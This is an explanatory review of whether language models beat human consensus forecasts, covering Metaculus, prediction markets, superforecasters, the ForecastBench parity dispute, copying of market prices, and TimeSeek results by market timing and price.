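# Do Language Models Know Where Their Judgment Beats Human Consensus?

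## What would it mean for a model to know where it beats the crowd?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions about future events, such as elections or interest rate changes, with a probability, say 55%. The most accurate human forecasts usually come from a *human consensus*, a single answer or probability that combines many people's judgments, such as a crowd median, a market price or an expert panel's verdict. In several tournaments, models now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters, so when a model and a consensus disagree, it is often unclear which deserves more trust. It would help to have *comparative self-assessment*, a model's estimate of whether its own answer will prove better than the consensus on a given question. This is a different ability from forecasting well, though it is easy to mistake evidence of one for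 evidence of the other.

### Where a human consensus comes from

A forecasting question asks for the probability of a future event. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a regularly updated test of forecasting systems, gives the example "Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election?" The wording must be precise enough that people will later agree on the answer. Metaculus, an online platform where thousands of people post forecasts, lists "When will the United States collapse?" as a poor question for this reason. Each Metaculus question has resolution criteria, which specify how its answer will be decided. Once the outcome is clear and an administrator has applied the criteria, the question is *resolved* and its forecasts can be scored.

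Metaculus forms its consensus by taking the median of its users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. In a worked example on the site, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the community prediction is 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws, the prediction falls to 50%. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the outliers are, so the original prediction would have been 60% even if the lowest forecast had been 1%. Metaculus leaves bots out of the calculation by default.

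On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of about 30% (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024, *Crowd Prediction Systems*). A small group of active traders can set that price, so it may not match the average trader's opinion. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) studied trading on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, before the 2024 election. The traders were 86% male and half were under 30. Those with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets had no relation to the politics of their home areas. Beating such a market means beating its most active traders, which is harder than beating its typical user.

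A third route is to select accurate forecasters before combining their forecasts. A *superforecaster* is someone with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a US intelligence forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015, gave the name to the top 2% of its forecasters each season. When combining forecasts, the team gave more weight to people with better records, then moved the result away from 50% because averages tend to be too close to it. With the setting it used for elite teams, an average of 70% became about 75%. On 136 questions, Atanasov and colleagues found that small elite crowds had about 21% less error than ordinary crowds three times their size. Whether people traded on a market or submitted probabilities made no significant difference to accuracy.

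Expert panels select people by credentials instead. Three radiologists might read the same scan and settle the diagnosis by majority vote. Atanasov and colleagues cite earlier work in which education, professional experience and eminence had surprisingly little to do with forecasting accuracy, so credentials don't guarantee good judgment. Panels also have a problem that markets mostly avoid. If the diagnosis can't be checked against a later outcome, the panel's verdict may have to serve as the correct answer, and then no model can outscore the panel.

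Pooled judgments are hard to beat because individual errors partly cancel. The squared error of the mean forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. If the event happens, the earlier forecasts of 80%, 60% and 20% have an average squared error of 0.280. Their mean, 53.3%, has a squared error of 0.218, and the difference of 0.062 is the variance. The difference would be the same if the event did not happen. This relationship is not guaranteed for the median, though the median usually behaves similarly in practice.

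*When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) showed that a weighted average is almost always a better choice than one selected member, even when the members share biases or their judgments are not independent. The exception is when the best member can be identified with certainty. This is hard because, although someone in the crowd usually turns out to have been closer than the average, it is rarely obvious beforehand who.

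*Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that compared individuals' answers with the crowd's. About 1,700 people answered questions from a pool of 1,000, spread over 50 subjects. On a single numerical question, the crowd's answer ranked on average at the 66th percentile of individual answers, so roughly a third of people did better. Over all 20 questions in a subject, the crowd ranked at about the 86th percentile. Most people who beat the crowd once did not do so consistently, except in subjects where people differed in expertise. Some people were consistently better than the crowd at estimating the populations of countries. Hardly anyone was consistently better at guessing retail prices, so beating the crowd on one price is a poor reason to expect to beat it on the next.

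### Keeping score

*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) illustrates the comparison with the question of whether the US Federal Reserve will cut interest rates at its next meeting. The market price implies a 70% chance, and a language model's forecast is 55%.

The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower is better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. If the Fed cuts rates, the market's squared error is 0.3², or 0.09, and the model's is 0.45², or 0.2025. If it does not, the market's is 0.49 and the model's is 0.3025. The model wins, meaning it has the smaller error, by 0.1875 if there is no cut and loses by 0.1125 if there is one. Its expected gain therefore depends on the size of these margins as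 well as on its chance of winning.

One meeting cannot show which probability was better, since either outcome is compatible with both. Suppose there are 100 separate questions, and on each one the market's probability is 70% and the model's is 55%. Which forecast does better depends on how many of the events happen. The *Brier skill score* in the last column is one minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the consensus's, so a score above zero means the model did better.

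| Events that happen, out of 100 | Market's Brier score | Model's Brier score | Model's Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.2500 | 0.2425 | 0.03 |
| 65 | 0.2300 | 0.2375 | −0.03 |
| 70 | 0.2100 | 0.2325 | −0.11 |

A difference of ten events in a hundred is enough to turn a small win for the model into a clear loss. Chance alone can easily produce a difference that large, so forecasting studies need many resolved questions.

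In the middle row, the model is worse than the market, yet a forecast of 65%, a third of the way from the market's figure to the model's, would score 0.2275, better than either. Tiwari and colleagues therefore distinguish *replacement advantage*, the reduction in error from replacing the consensus with the model's forecast, from *combination value*, the reduction from combining the two in the best fixed proportion. In the middle row, the replacement advantage is −0.0075 and the combination value is 0.0025. In real data covering 4,974 resolved questions, the best of the four open models they tested had about 25% more error than the outside forecast, but mixing the models in still cut that forecast's error by 3.35%. On a later, smaller set of questions, the gain was of similar size but could have been chance.

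*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) defines *calibration* as events given probability *p* occurring with frequency *p*. Suppose a market gives each of 100 events a 70% chance and a model gives each 55%. If 60 of the events happen, the market's forecasts were ten points too high and the model's were five points too low.

But good calibration does not make someone a good forecaster. A person who knows that 60% of a set of events will happen, and answers 60% for each one, is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which events are more likely. Atanasov and colleagues measured calibration separately from discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Teams of superforecasters and teams of ordinary forecasters had almost the same calibration error (0.009 and 0.008), but the superforecasters had better discrimination (0.44 against 0.37) and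 were clearly more accurate.

The last measure, *AUC*, or area under the curve, applies to any signal that might show where a model will win. It is the chance that the signal ranks a random win above a random loss, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, a model might rate its chance of beating the market at 80% and 40% on two questions it goes on to win, and at 60% and 30% on two it loses. The win has the higher rating in three of the four possible win-loss pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Halving all four ratings would not change the AUC, because it depends only on their order.

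### Three different claims

Saying that a model beats the crowd can mean that its average error is lower over a large set of questions. It can also mean that the model does better on a kind of question that an analyst can name, such as local elections or questions that few people have forecast. The strongest version is that the model can identify, before the outcomes are known, the questions on which it will do better. A tournament win alone is evidence only about average accuracy.

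A model can be better than the market on average without knowing which questions it is better on. Suppose it beats the market on 60 questions out of 100 and always gives its chance of winning as 60%. Those answers are perfectly calibrated, but they have an AUC of 0.5 and are useless for choosing among the questions.

A model might lose to the market on 80 questions out of 100 but correctly flag the 20 it will win. If each win or loss is worth 0.05 in squared error, a user who followed this model on every question would raise their average error by 0.03 compared with the market. Following it only on the flagged questions would lower the error by 0.01, the same improvement as following the 60-win model on every question. Correctly flagging its wins may therefore make a poor forecaster as useful as a good one without that ability.

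The 2024 election provided a real example of a nameable advantage without either of the others. Crane and Strumpf found that FiveThirtyEight's statistical model, which cannot assess itself, was less accurate than Kalshi's market prices in the national presidential race and across 19 Senate races. In 24 House districts, the model was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.192 compared with the market's 0.241. Kalshi had opened those contracts only six days before the vote, and they drew under $250,000 in total, so it is plausible that too few informed traders took part. Still, 24 races on a single night are thin evidence, and Crane and Strumpf identified the pattern after the results were in.

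Even with far more data, it is hard to identify the kinds of question where a crowd is weak. Bettors have long tended to overpay for unlikely outcomes, and Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, looked for this bias in 588 million trades on Polymarket. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19 cents per dollar spent, although the margin of error includes zero. When they grouped related contracts by event and counted every event equally, the same purchases gained 4 cents per dollar. In sports, long shots made money under both of the paper's main calculations. Whether the market overprices long shots may therefore depend on how one counts. A claim that a model beats the crowd in some category has the same weakness unless someone fixes the category and the counting rule in advance.

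Knowing where it beats the crowd also differs from a model's ordinary confidence. A model may have good reason to give a senator a 98% chance of holding a safe seat, but it has no edge if the market is also at 98%. In the Federal Reserve example, a forecast of 55% is close to complete uncertainty about the outcome, yet the model might have strong grounds for thinking the market's 70% is too high, perhaps because traders have not yet absorbed a new inflation report. To know that its forecast is better than other people's, a model needs information about their mistakes as well as about the event. *Verbal confidence*, the probability of being right that a model states about its own answer, need not contain any information about other people's mistakes, since the questions that are hard for a model are often hard for everyone. Researchers have run few direct tests of comparative self-assessment,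 and those used small open models.

Users already have to decide how much to rely on a model's forecast when it differs from the crowd's. Someone considering refinancing a loan might see a prediction market put a relevant event at 70% and a model put it at 55%. If the model's judgment of where it beats the market is uninformative, it makes sense to follow a fixed rule based on its past results, either ignoring the model or giving it the same weight every time. If that judgment is informative, the user can keep the market's figure on most questions and depart from it on the few where the model is likely to be more accurate.

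## Do models beat human consensus, or repeat it?

Language models have only recently caught up with strong human forecasters. Models from 2023 often did about as well as random guessing on questions about future events, and they were overconfident, which scoring rules penalize heavily. Models have done much better in contests held since then, but in some of these the model could see a human forecast before giving its own. A model that repeats a good consensus will score about as well as the consensus.

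### Ten professionals against ten bots

FutureEval is a series of tournaments in which Metaculus compares *bots*, automated forecasters built on language models, with hand-picked professional forecasters. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so a bot could not be selected for being lucky on the shared ones. It then combined each team's forecasts for each question into one, using the median for yes/no questions. The bots could not copy the professionals' forecasts because they could not see them.

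The score compares the probabilities the two teams assigned to the outcome that occurred. On a yes/no question, it is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the professionals'. Zero means the teams did equally well. If the professionals give an event 80%, the bots give it 65% and it happens, the bots score about −21.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question | Statistically significant win for the professionals? |
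|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In mid-2025 the professionals clearly led the bots, whose score had a 95% confidence interval of −28.63 to −11.41, according to Metaculus. A year later the lead had almost gone. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a summer gap of 0.26 points with a p-value of 0.935, which means that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. The teams may still not have been equal, since the spring interval of −4.87 to 2.37 allows for a modest advantage on either side.

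The near-tie was between a team of bots and a team of professionals, and individual bots did worse. Nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot in spring, and four of the ten did so in summer. Against the professional team, the top spring bot scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots eventually lowered the score, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Someone who asks a single chatbot for a probability is therefore not getting the team forecast that nearly tied with the professionals.

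In spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the two teams' totals were nearly even because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. A user who could tell in advance which questions the bots would win would have gained a lot by switching between the teams. The tournament did not test whether anyone, including the bots, could predict this.

### The Metaculus Cup

In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest, people and AI systems forecast the same questions, about fifty in all. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people finished first and second in spring 2026, and a system from the forecasting company Preseen came third. By September 2026 an AI system had won the cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

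Luck can have a large effect on results from only fifty questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares such results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests. De Neufville works with Preseen, so this caution goes against the company's interest. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but by August 2026 thought they were close.

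Cup rankings also depend on how many questions an entrant answers. Metaculus enters its own bots, which run general-purpose models with a news search. According to its review *AI forecasting in 2026*, one that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring cup, roughly the top 3%. It was also 33rd among the 54 who forecast more than three-quarters of the questions, slightly below the middle. Most of the people it beat had skipped at least a quarter of the questions. The systems at the top of the cup are usually specialised and combine language models with their own research and forecasting procedures. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimated in November that general models were about six months behind these specialised systems.

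### The dispute over parity

The best-known claim that AI has caught up with superforecasters comes from ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Half of the questions in each round are *dataset questions*, which the Institute generates from templates and regularly updated data such as stock prices and economic statistics. The other half are *market questions*, which it takes from prediction markets and forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus.

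ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index by taking the square root, subtracting it from one and multiplying by 100. A perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always answers 50% gets 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reported that superforecasters scored 68.9 and the best specialised AI systems scored 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models with no special tuning scored just over 61.

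In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. In a test of whether it was as accurate as superforecasters, the p-value was 0.41, and for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind it was between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a real difference too small for the benchmark to detect.

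Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no named AI system had done before. The Institute considered this significant because dataset questions favour machines, which can quickly look up data and calculate how often similar events have happened. Market questions more often call for judgment about a one-off event.

The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and the AI systems have since answered different questions. To compare them on market questions, the Institute subtracts the market's squared error on each question from the forecaster's. A person who beat the market by 0.02 in 2024 then counts as equal to a system that beats it by 0.02 in 2026. This is reasonable if beating the market was equally hard in both periods, but nobody can check that from the scores alone. The Institute warned that its extrapolation "grows less reliable over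 time" and that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially. It described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and businesses, has been the main critic of the parity claim. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but several of its objections are sound. In April 2026, its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out that early headlines about parity relied on a preliminary leaderboard that included only dataset questions. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard in March, but only one still did by mid-April. On market questions, superforecasters led the nearest AI system by 80.3 to 75.8.

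By August the superforecasters had lost that lead, with an index of 75.6 to Cassi's 76.6. Their forecasts had not changed, and most of the fall in their index came from how ForecastBench calculates it. After subtracting the market's error, ForecastBench adds back the market's average error across the whole question pool. That average had risen by more than a third as harder questions entered the pool. This adjustment is the same for everyone and cannot change the ranking, so Cassi's move into first place reflects better forecasts relative to the market.

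Good Judgment also objected to the conditions under which the superforecasters worked. They had many questions and little time, and did not work in teams. An average of about eight forecast each question, whereas the company normally assigns at least 16, who discuss the question and update their forecasts as news arrives. In *Not So Fast*, its reply to the July announcement, Good Judgment added that some market questions are effectively dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. These points suggest that ForecastBench understates what superforecasters can do at their best, but they do not undermine the narrower claim that AI systems have matched what superforecasters did in the 2024 exercise.

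FutureEval avoids the problem of old human forecasts, because people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Good Judgment's July reply cited Metaculus as reporting that its professionals had led in every quarterly competition "by a large margin". That was fair in mid-2025 but no longer in spring 2026. Good Judgment also argues in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that Metaculus's professionals are not the same as its own superforecasters, whose accuracy comes partly from working in teams. The company says it has invited the leading AI companies to a direct contest and none has accepted.

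### What copying the price would score

Good Judgment's most serious objection is that a model may score well on market questions without forecasting, because ForecastBench includes the market's price in the prompt. The Institute itself had found that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. The model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference between its forecast and the price was half a percentage point.

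*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum analysis with public code, calculates what a forecaster would score by submitting that price unchanged. Entrants see the price from the day the Institute compiled the questions, ten days before forecasts are due, but ForecastBench compares their forecasts with the price on the due date. Over 3,175 resolved questions, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767, so ten days of news and trading made the market noticeably more accurate.

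| Forecast | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cassi | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Market price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Market price in the prompt, submitted unchanged | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |

On the published leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries (about three-quarters) scored no higher than an entrant would have by copying the price in the prompt.

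Dominus also tested whether chance could explain the differences. For each of 527 forecasters with at least 50 resolved market questions, Dominus repeatedly drew random samples of the questions to see how much the average score varied. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 forecasters were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

Dominus says the 442 lost to the price they were given, which slightly overstates the result. The test compared them with the due-date price, which was not in the prompt. An entrant that copied the older price exactly would do slightly worse than the due-date price and, with enough questions, could be among the 442. The count of 204 out of 273 better indicates how many entrants failed to improve on what they saw, although it doesn't account for luck.

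Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to a clear win over the market. Without the correction, both were significantly better than the due-date price, by 0.022 and 0.017 in Brier score. Dominus thinks it is fair to omit the correction for these two because other people had singled them out before the analysis began. This is a good argument for the superforecasters, whom the Institute had chosen as its human benchmark in 2024, though their result rests on only 57 resolved questions. The argument is weaker for Cassi, because the Institute drew attention to it for already being ahead on the same leaderboard, and the best of several hundred entrants will usually have had some luck.

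The last two rows of the table come from a more direct comparison. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models twice on identical questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without it. Dominus compared 30 such pairs of runs. The price improved the score in 29 of them, with a median gain of 15.7 index points. The models did little better without the price than they would have by answering 50% to every question. Their scores looked respectable when they had the price, but they would have scored even better by submitting it unchanged.

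These baseline models lack the search tools and elaborate procedures of the leading entrants, so the result does not show that Cassi depends on the market price to the same extent. Forecasts close to the market price are also poor evidence of copying. One anonymous system among the top 30 entries was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of its forecasts. But about half of all market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, and independent forecasters will often agree that something is almost certain. The superforecasters also had the prices, and one of them wrote of a question, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

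*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (June 2026), a preprint from Vaticinus Research, estimated how much information general-purpose models add to the market price. Across 25 ForecastBench rounds, the amount stayed close to zero and did not grow with model size. Superforecasters added far more in the one round for which their forecasts are public. The preprint predates the Institute's announcement about Cassi, and its result may not apply to specialised systems.

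The Institute has been open about most of this. It published the GPT-4.5 finding and noted in its original ForecastBench paper that the best models on market questions had all been given the crowd's forecast. Its scoring rule is based on the principle that a forecaster should rank above the market only by outperforming it. Because entrants can use search tools to find newer information, the Institute compares them with the due-date price. It also publishes a separate leaderboard for models that did not receive the price, although it told Dominus that it plans to retire that leaderboard.

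### The Federal Reserve test

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes a test in which the Financial Times compared an AI system with both the market and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The system forecast past decisions from November 2024 onwards, with controls to keep it from using knowledge of the results. It was only as accurate as the market. Harford, who writes for the Financial Times, summarises the result the same way.

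The system probably ties with the market because it starts from market forecasts and rarely moves far from them. Before the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, it listed Polymarket and CME FedWatch, a tool that derives probabilities from futures prices, among its starting points. The Financial Times concluded that the system "does not yet possess the judgment to see where the market errs".

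The tie with the market doesn't show whether the system could have matched the market's accuracy from economic data alone. It might have been able to and used the trackers only as a check, or it might have had nothing of its own to add. Its written explanation supports the second possibility but doesn't settle it, since a model's account of its reasoning may not match what determined its answer. The test was also small. The Fed normally holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so the period contained only about 14 decisions.

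Superforecasters have done better on the same subject. According to Good Judgment's *Alternative data*, an earlier Financial Times analysis found them 30% more accurate on average than futures markets in 2024 and 2025. Good Judgment gives the example of September 2025, when its forecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at one point below 90%. The Fed did cut, but one decision is weak evidence. If the market was at 92%, its squared error was only 0.0064, compared with zero for the superforecasters.

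Good Judgment also argues that an AI tied to market trackers will overreact to the news whenever the market does. That is true of any forecaster, human or machine, that always follows the market. The problem comes from how this system gathered its evidence, and a developer could build one that makes its forecast before looking at any price.

### Why the order matters

Suppose a market is at 70% and a model that has seen the price forecasts 68%. The model may have worked out 68% independently. It may have first estimated 40%, then deferred almost entirely to the market. Or it may have had no estimate of its own and changed the market's number slightly to make the forecast look independent. All three produce the same forecast and so get the same score, and most of the credit for it belongs to the traders who set the price.

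A model that clearly beats the market price must have added something, but not necessarily judgment. On ForecastBench, an entrant could gain about 1.3 index points over the price in its prompt by looking up the market again on the due date. Cassi beat the prompt price by 5.7 points, which is more than an updated price alone can explain. Averaging prices from several markets on the same event might bring a further gain, but the forecast would still rely on human opinion, collected in a better way.

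It is easier to show that a model's judgment is independent if the model commits to a probability before it sees the consensus. FutureEval comes closer to this than ForecastBench because its bots could not see the forecasts they were competing against. But a bot that searches the web may still find another consensus forecast, such as a prediction market on the same event.

A model that sees the price first can still be useful, and may even be able to identify where it has an edge. For example, a model might repeat the market's price on 90 questions and depart from it on ten, cutting the squared error by 0.05 each time. Its average gain over the 100 questions would be only 0.005, which would look negligible on a leaderboard even though all ten departures reduced the error. Another model could make the same average gain by departing from the price on every question, with large improvements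 on some and large losses on others. Telling the two apart requires looking at the individual questions where each model disagrees with the market.

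## On which forecasting questions do models do better than the crowd, and on which worse?

A model can predict where it will beat the crowd only if its wins follow a pattern. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of such a pattern. It compared ten models' forecasts with prices on Kalshi. The models did best soon after a market opened and when its price was close to 50%. They did far worse than the market shortly before it closed and when traders were nearly certain of the outcome.

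### Early markets and uncertain prices

Lee and colleagues chose 150 yes/no markets, 30 in each of five subjects, that resolved after the models' training data ended. Each model forecast every market at five points, from 1% to 99% of the way between its opening and closing. For a market of the median length, 89 days, the first point is about a day after opening and the last about a day before closing. The models made one set of forecasts with web search, limited to pages from before the forecast date, and one without. The prompts left out the market price so models could not copy it from there, although a search might still have turned up a price.

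The table gives Brier skill scores for the forecasts made with a search, measured against the market price at the same moment.

| Point in the market's life | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Models ahead of the market, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.167 | +0.085 | 4 |
| 25% | +0.059 | −0.095 | 1 |
| 50% | −0.136 | −0.344 | 0 |
| 75% | −0.165 | −0.595 | 0 |
| 99% | −0.829 | −0.960 | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the ten models, had about 17% less error than the market just after it opened and 83% more just before it closed. Over all five dates, the model had about 7% more error than the market.

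Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and 150 markets is a small sample, so the gap between Claude and GPT-5.2 on the first date may be due to chance. The decline over time is more convincing, because nine of the ten models got worse relative to the market at every step, and the tenth recovered only slightly at the end. But all ten forecast the same markets, so their results are much weaker evidence than ten separate experiments would be.

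The results by market price show a similar decline.

| Market price | Forecasts per model | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Models ahead of the market, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% (toss-ups) | 129 | +0.301 | +0.217 | 7 |
| 30% to 40%, or 60% to 70% | 100 | +0.074 | −0.001 | 2 |
| 10% to 30%, or 70% to 90% | 267 | −0.188 | −0.433 | 0 |
| Below 10%, or above 90% (near-certain) | 254 | −0.692 | −1.069 | 0 |

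These may not be two separate patterns. Prices usually move towards 0% or 100% as the outcome becomes clear, so late markets tend to be near-certain. Comparing early and late forecasts at the same price would separate the two, but Lee and colleagues do not do this.

The skill score also makes the losses on near-certain markets look larger than they are, because it divides by the market's own error, which is tiny on those questions. If a price of 5% is calibrated, its expected Brier score is 0.0475, and a skill score of −0.692 adds only 0.033 to that. On a toss-up, the market's expected score is about 0.25, so Claude's skill score of +0.301 is a gain of about 0.075. Per question, Claude gained roughly twice as much on toss-ups as it lost on near-certain markets. It still lost overall because the questions where it did worse outnumbered those where it did better.

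A user could decide when to follow Claude by looking only at the market price. If prices were roughly calibrated, following Claude when the price was between 30% and 70%, and the market otherwise, would have cut the market's error by about 10%. This estimate is probably too high because the cut-offs were chosen after seeing the results. Still, a model that can identify where it beats the market should do better than this rule.

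Part of the models' advantage on toss-ups may also come from a general lean towards no. Of the 150 markets, 73% resolved no. If the toss-ups resolved no equally often, a forecaster who answered 27% to every one of them, without reading the question, would have had a skill score of about +0.21. GPT-5.2's score is almost exactly the same, and only Claude's is clearly higher. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the imbalance could favour cautious forecasts, but they do not report how often the toss-ups resolved no.

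### An earlier version of the same result

Earlier models showed the same pattern. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built a system that searched for news, summarised it and averaged several forecasts from GPT-4-generation models. They tested it on 914 questions from five forecasting platforms, at up to five dates per question. Overall, the system was clearly less accurate than the crowd, with a Brier score of 0.179 against the crowd's 0.149.

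When the crowd's prediction was between 30% and 70%, the system scored 0.238 and the crowd 0.240. When the forecast also came from one of the first three dates and the search had found at least five relevant articles, the system scored 0.240 and the crowd 0.247. Forecasts that met all three conditions made up 22% of the total.

This win was over a crowd about as accurate as answering 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25. The margin of 0.007 is also not much larger than the standard errors of the two scores, 0.005 and 0.004. Halawi and colleagues say these standard errors are probably too low because the calculation treats repeated forecasts on a question as independent.

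Of the three conditions, only the crowd's uncertainty was enough by itself to bring the system level with the crowd. Restricting the comparison to early dates narrowed the gap, but the crowd still scored better, at 0.162 to the system's 0.186. Requiring five or more articles improved both scores but widened the gap, because the crowd's score improved more, to 0.142 against the system's 0.175.

In both studies, averaging the model's forecasts with the crowd's helped even where the model was less accurate. The mean of Halawi and colleagues' system and the crowd scored 0.146 on all questions, slightly better than the crowd alone. In *TimeSeek*, the correlation between the size of a model's errors and the size of the market's ranged from 0.19 to 0.41, so the two often went wrong on different questions. Because their errors differ, a model can beat the crowd on some questions, and a self-aware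 model could know which ones.

### When Claude strongly disagreed with the market

One place to look for a model's advantage is its *disagreement* with the consensus, meaning the model's probability minus the consensus probability on the same question. In *TimeSeek*, Claude's probability differed from the consensus by more than 20 points in 303 of 750 forecasts. Claude beat the consensus in 80.9% of the 68 strong disagreements on toss-ups and 65.4% of the 52 in the next price band, but in only 19.8% of the 81 on near-certain markets. Lee and colleagues give no figure for the other 102 strong disagreements.

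They do not define a win either, but presumably Claude won when its forecast was closer to the outcome than the market price was. On a yes/no question, Claude would then win if its forecast was above the price and the event happened, or below the price and the event did not happen. For example, if the market is at 50% and Claude is at 25%, Claude wins if the event does not happen.

Claude's win rate of 19.8% is low, but higher than the market prices implied. Every price in this group was below 10% or above 90%, so a forecast more than 20 points away had to give an upset a higher chance than the market did, and Claude could win only if the upset happened. At a market price of 5%, for example, such a forecast must be above 25%. The prices implied at most eight upsets in the 81 cases, and there were 16. In the markets where Claude disagreed this much, an upset seems to have been about twice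 as likely as the price suggested, or more.

Claude nevertheless had a skill score of −0.720 on these cases, because it moved much too far from the price. Upsets happened in 19.8% of the cases. If the market had given an upset a 6% chance in every case, its Brier score would be 0.178 and Claude's would be 0.306. A forecaster would get the same score as Claude by giving an upset a 58% chance in every case.

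| Chance given to each upset | Brier score if 19.8% happen |
|---|---|
| 6% (market) | 0.178 |
| 20% | 0.159 |
| 58% (equivalent to Claude) | 0.306 |

The best of the three forecasts is about a quarter of the way from the market's figure to Claude's. Claude's forecast was therefore useful here, but a user who adopted it outright would have done far worse than the market.

The evidence for this is not strong, because several cases can come from the same market. If Claude expected an upset on four dates and the upset happened, it counts as four wins. If the 81 cases were independent and each had a 10% chance of an upset, luck would produce 16 or more upsets less than one time in a hundred. But if the cases came from 27 markets, each counted three times, there would have been about five upsets where the prices implied at most three, and luck would produce five or more about one time in eight.

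The toss-ups have the same problem. Their 68 cases could come from as few as 14 markets. If they resolved no as often as the rest, a forecaster who always answered 27% would have won 73% of them. Claude won 80.9%, which is not much better given so few markets.

The prompts left out the prices, so Claude also couldn't tell which of its forecasts disagreed strongly with the market, or which markets were toss-ups. Analysts found the pattern afterwards by comparing its forecasts with prices. Lee and colleagues suggest training a rule for when to forecast, when to search first and when to defer to the market, but they leave this to future work.

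### Subjects, and what searching changed

Claude beat the market in two of the five subjects. The last two columns compare each model's score with and without a web search.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Models ahead of the market, out of ten | Models that did better with a search | Average change from searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | +0.294 | 2 | 10 | +0.39 |
| Macroeconomics | +0.163 | 3 | 10 | +0.96 |
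| Science and technology | −0.154 | 0 | 4 | −0.03 |
| Politics | −0.379 | 0 | 3 | −0.08 |
| Financial markets | −0.609 | 0 | 5 | +0.07 |

Searching improved every model's overall score by 0.14 to 0.59, but most of the benefit came from macroeconomics and sports. In macroeconomics, searching raised Claude's score by 1.571. Claude beat the market there, but without searching it would have had about 2.4 times the market's error.

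On politics questions, most models did worse when they could search. GPT-5.2 almost matched the market from memory, scoring −0.005, but fell to −0.484 with search. It presumably gave too much weight to some of what it found. A model that judged its edge over the market by how much relevant news it had read would have overestimated it here.

The number of searches is another possible signal, because it is known before the outcome. Claude scored +0.109 when it made four to seven searches and −0.115 when it made 13 or more. It scored −0.811 when it made three or fewer, but this happened in only 48 forecasts. Claude chose how many searches to make and may have searched most on the questions it found hardest, so limiting it to seven would not necessarily help.

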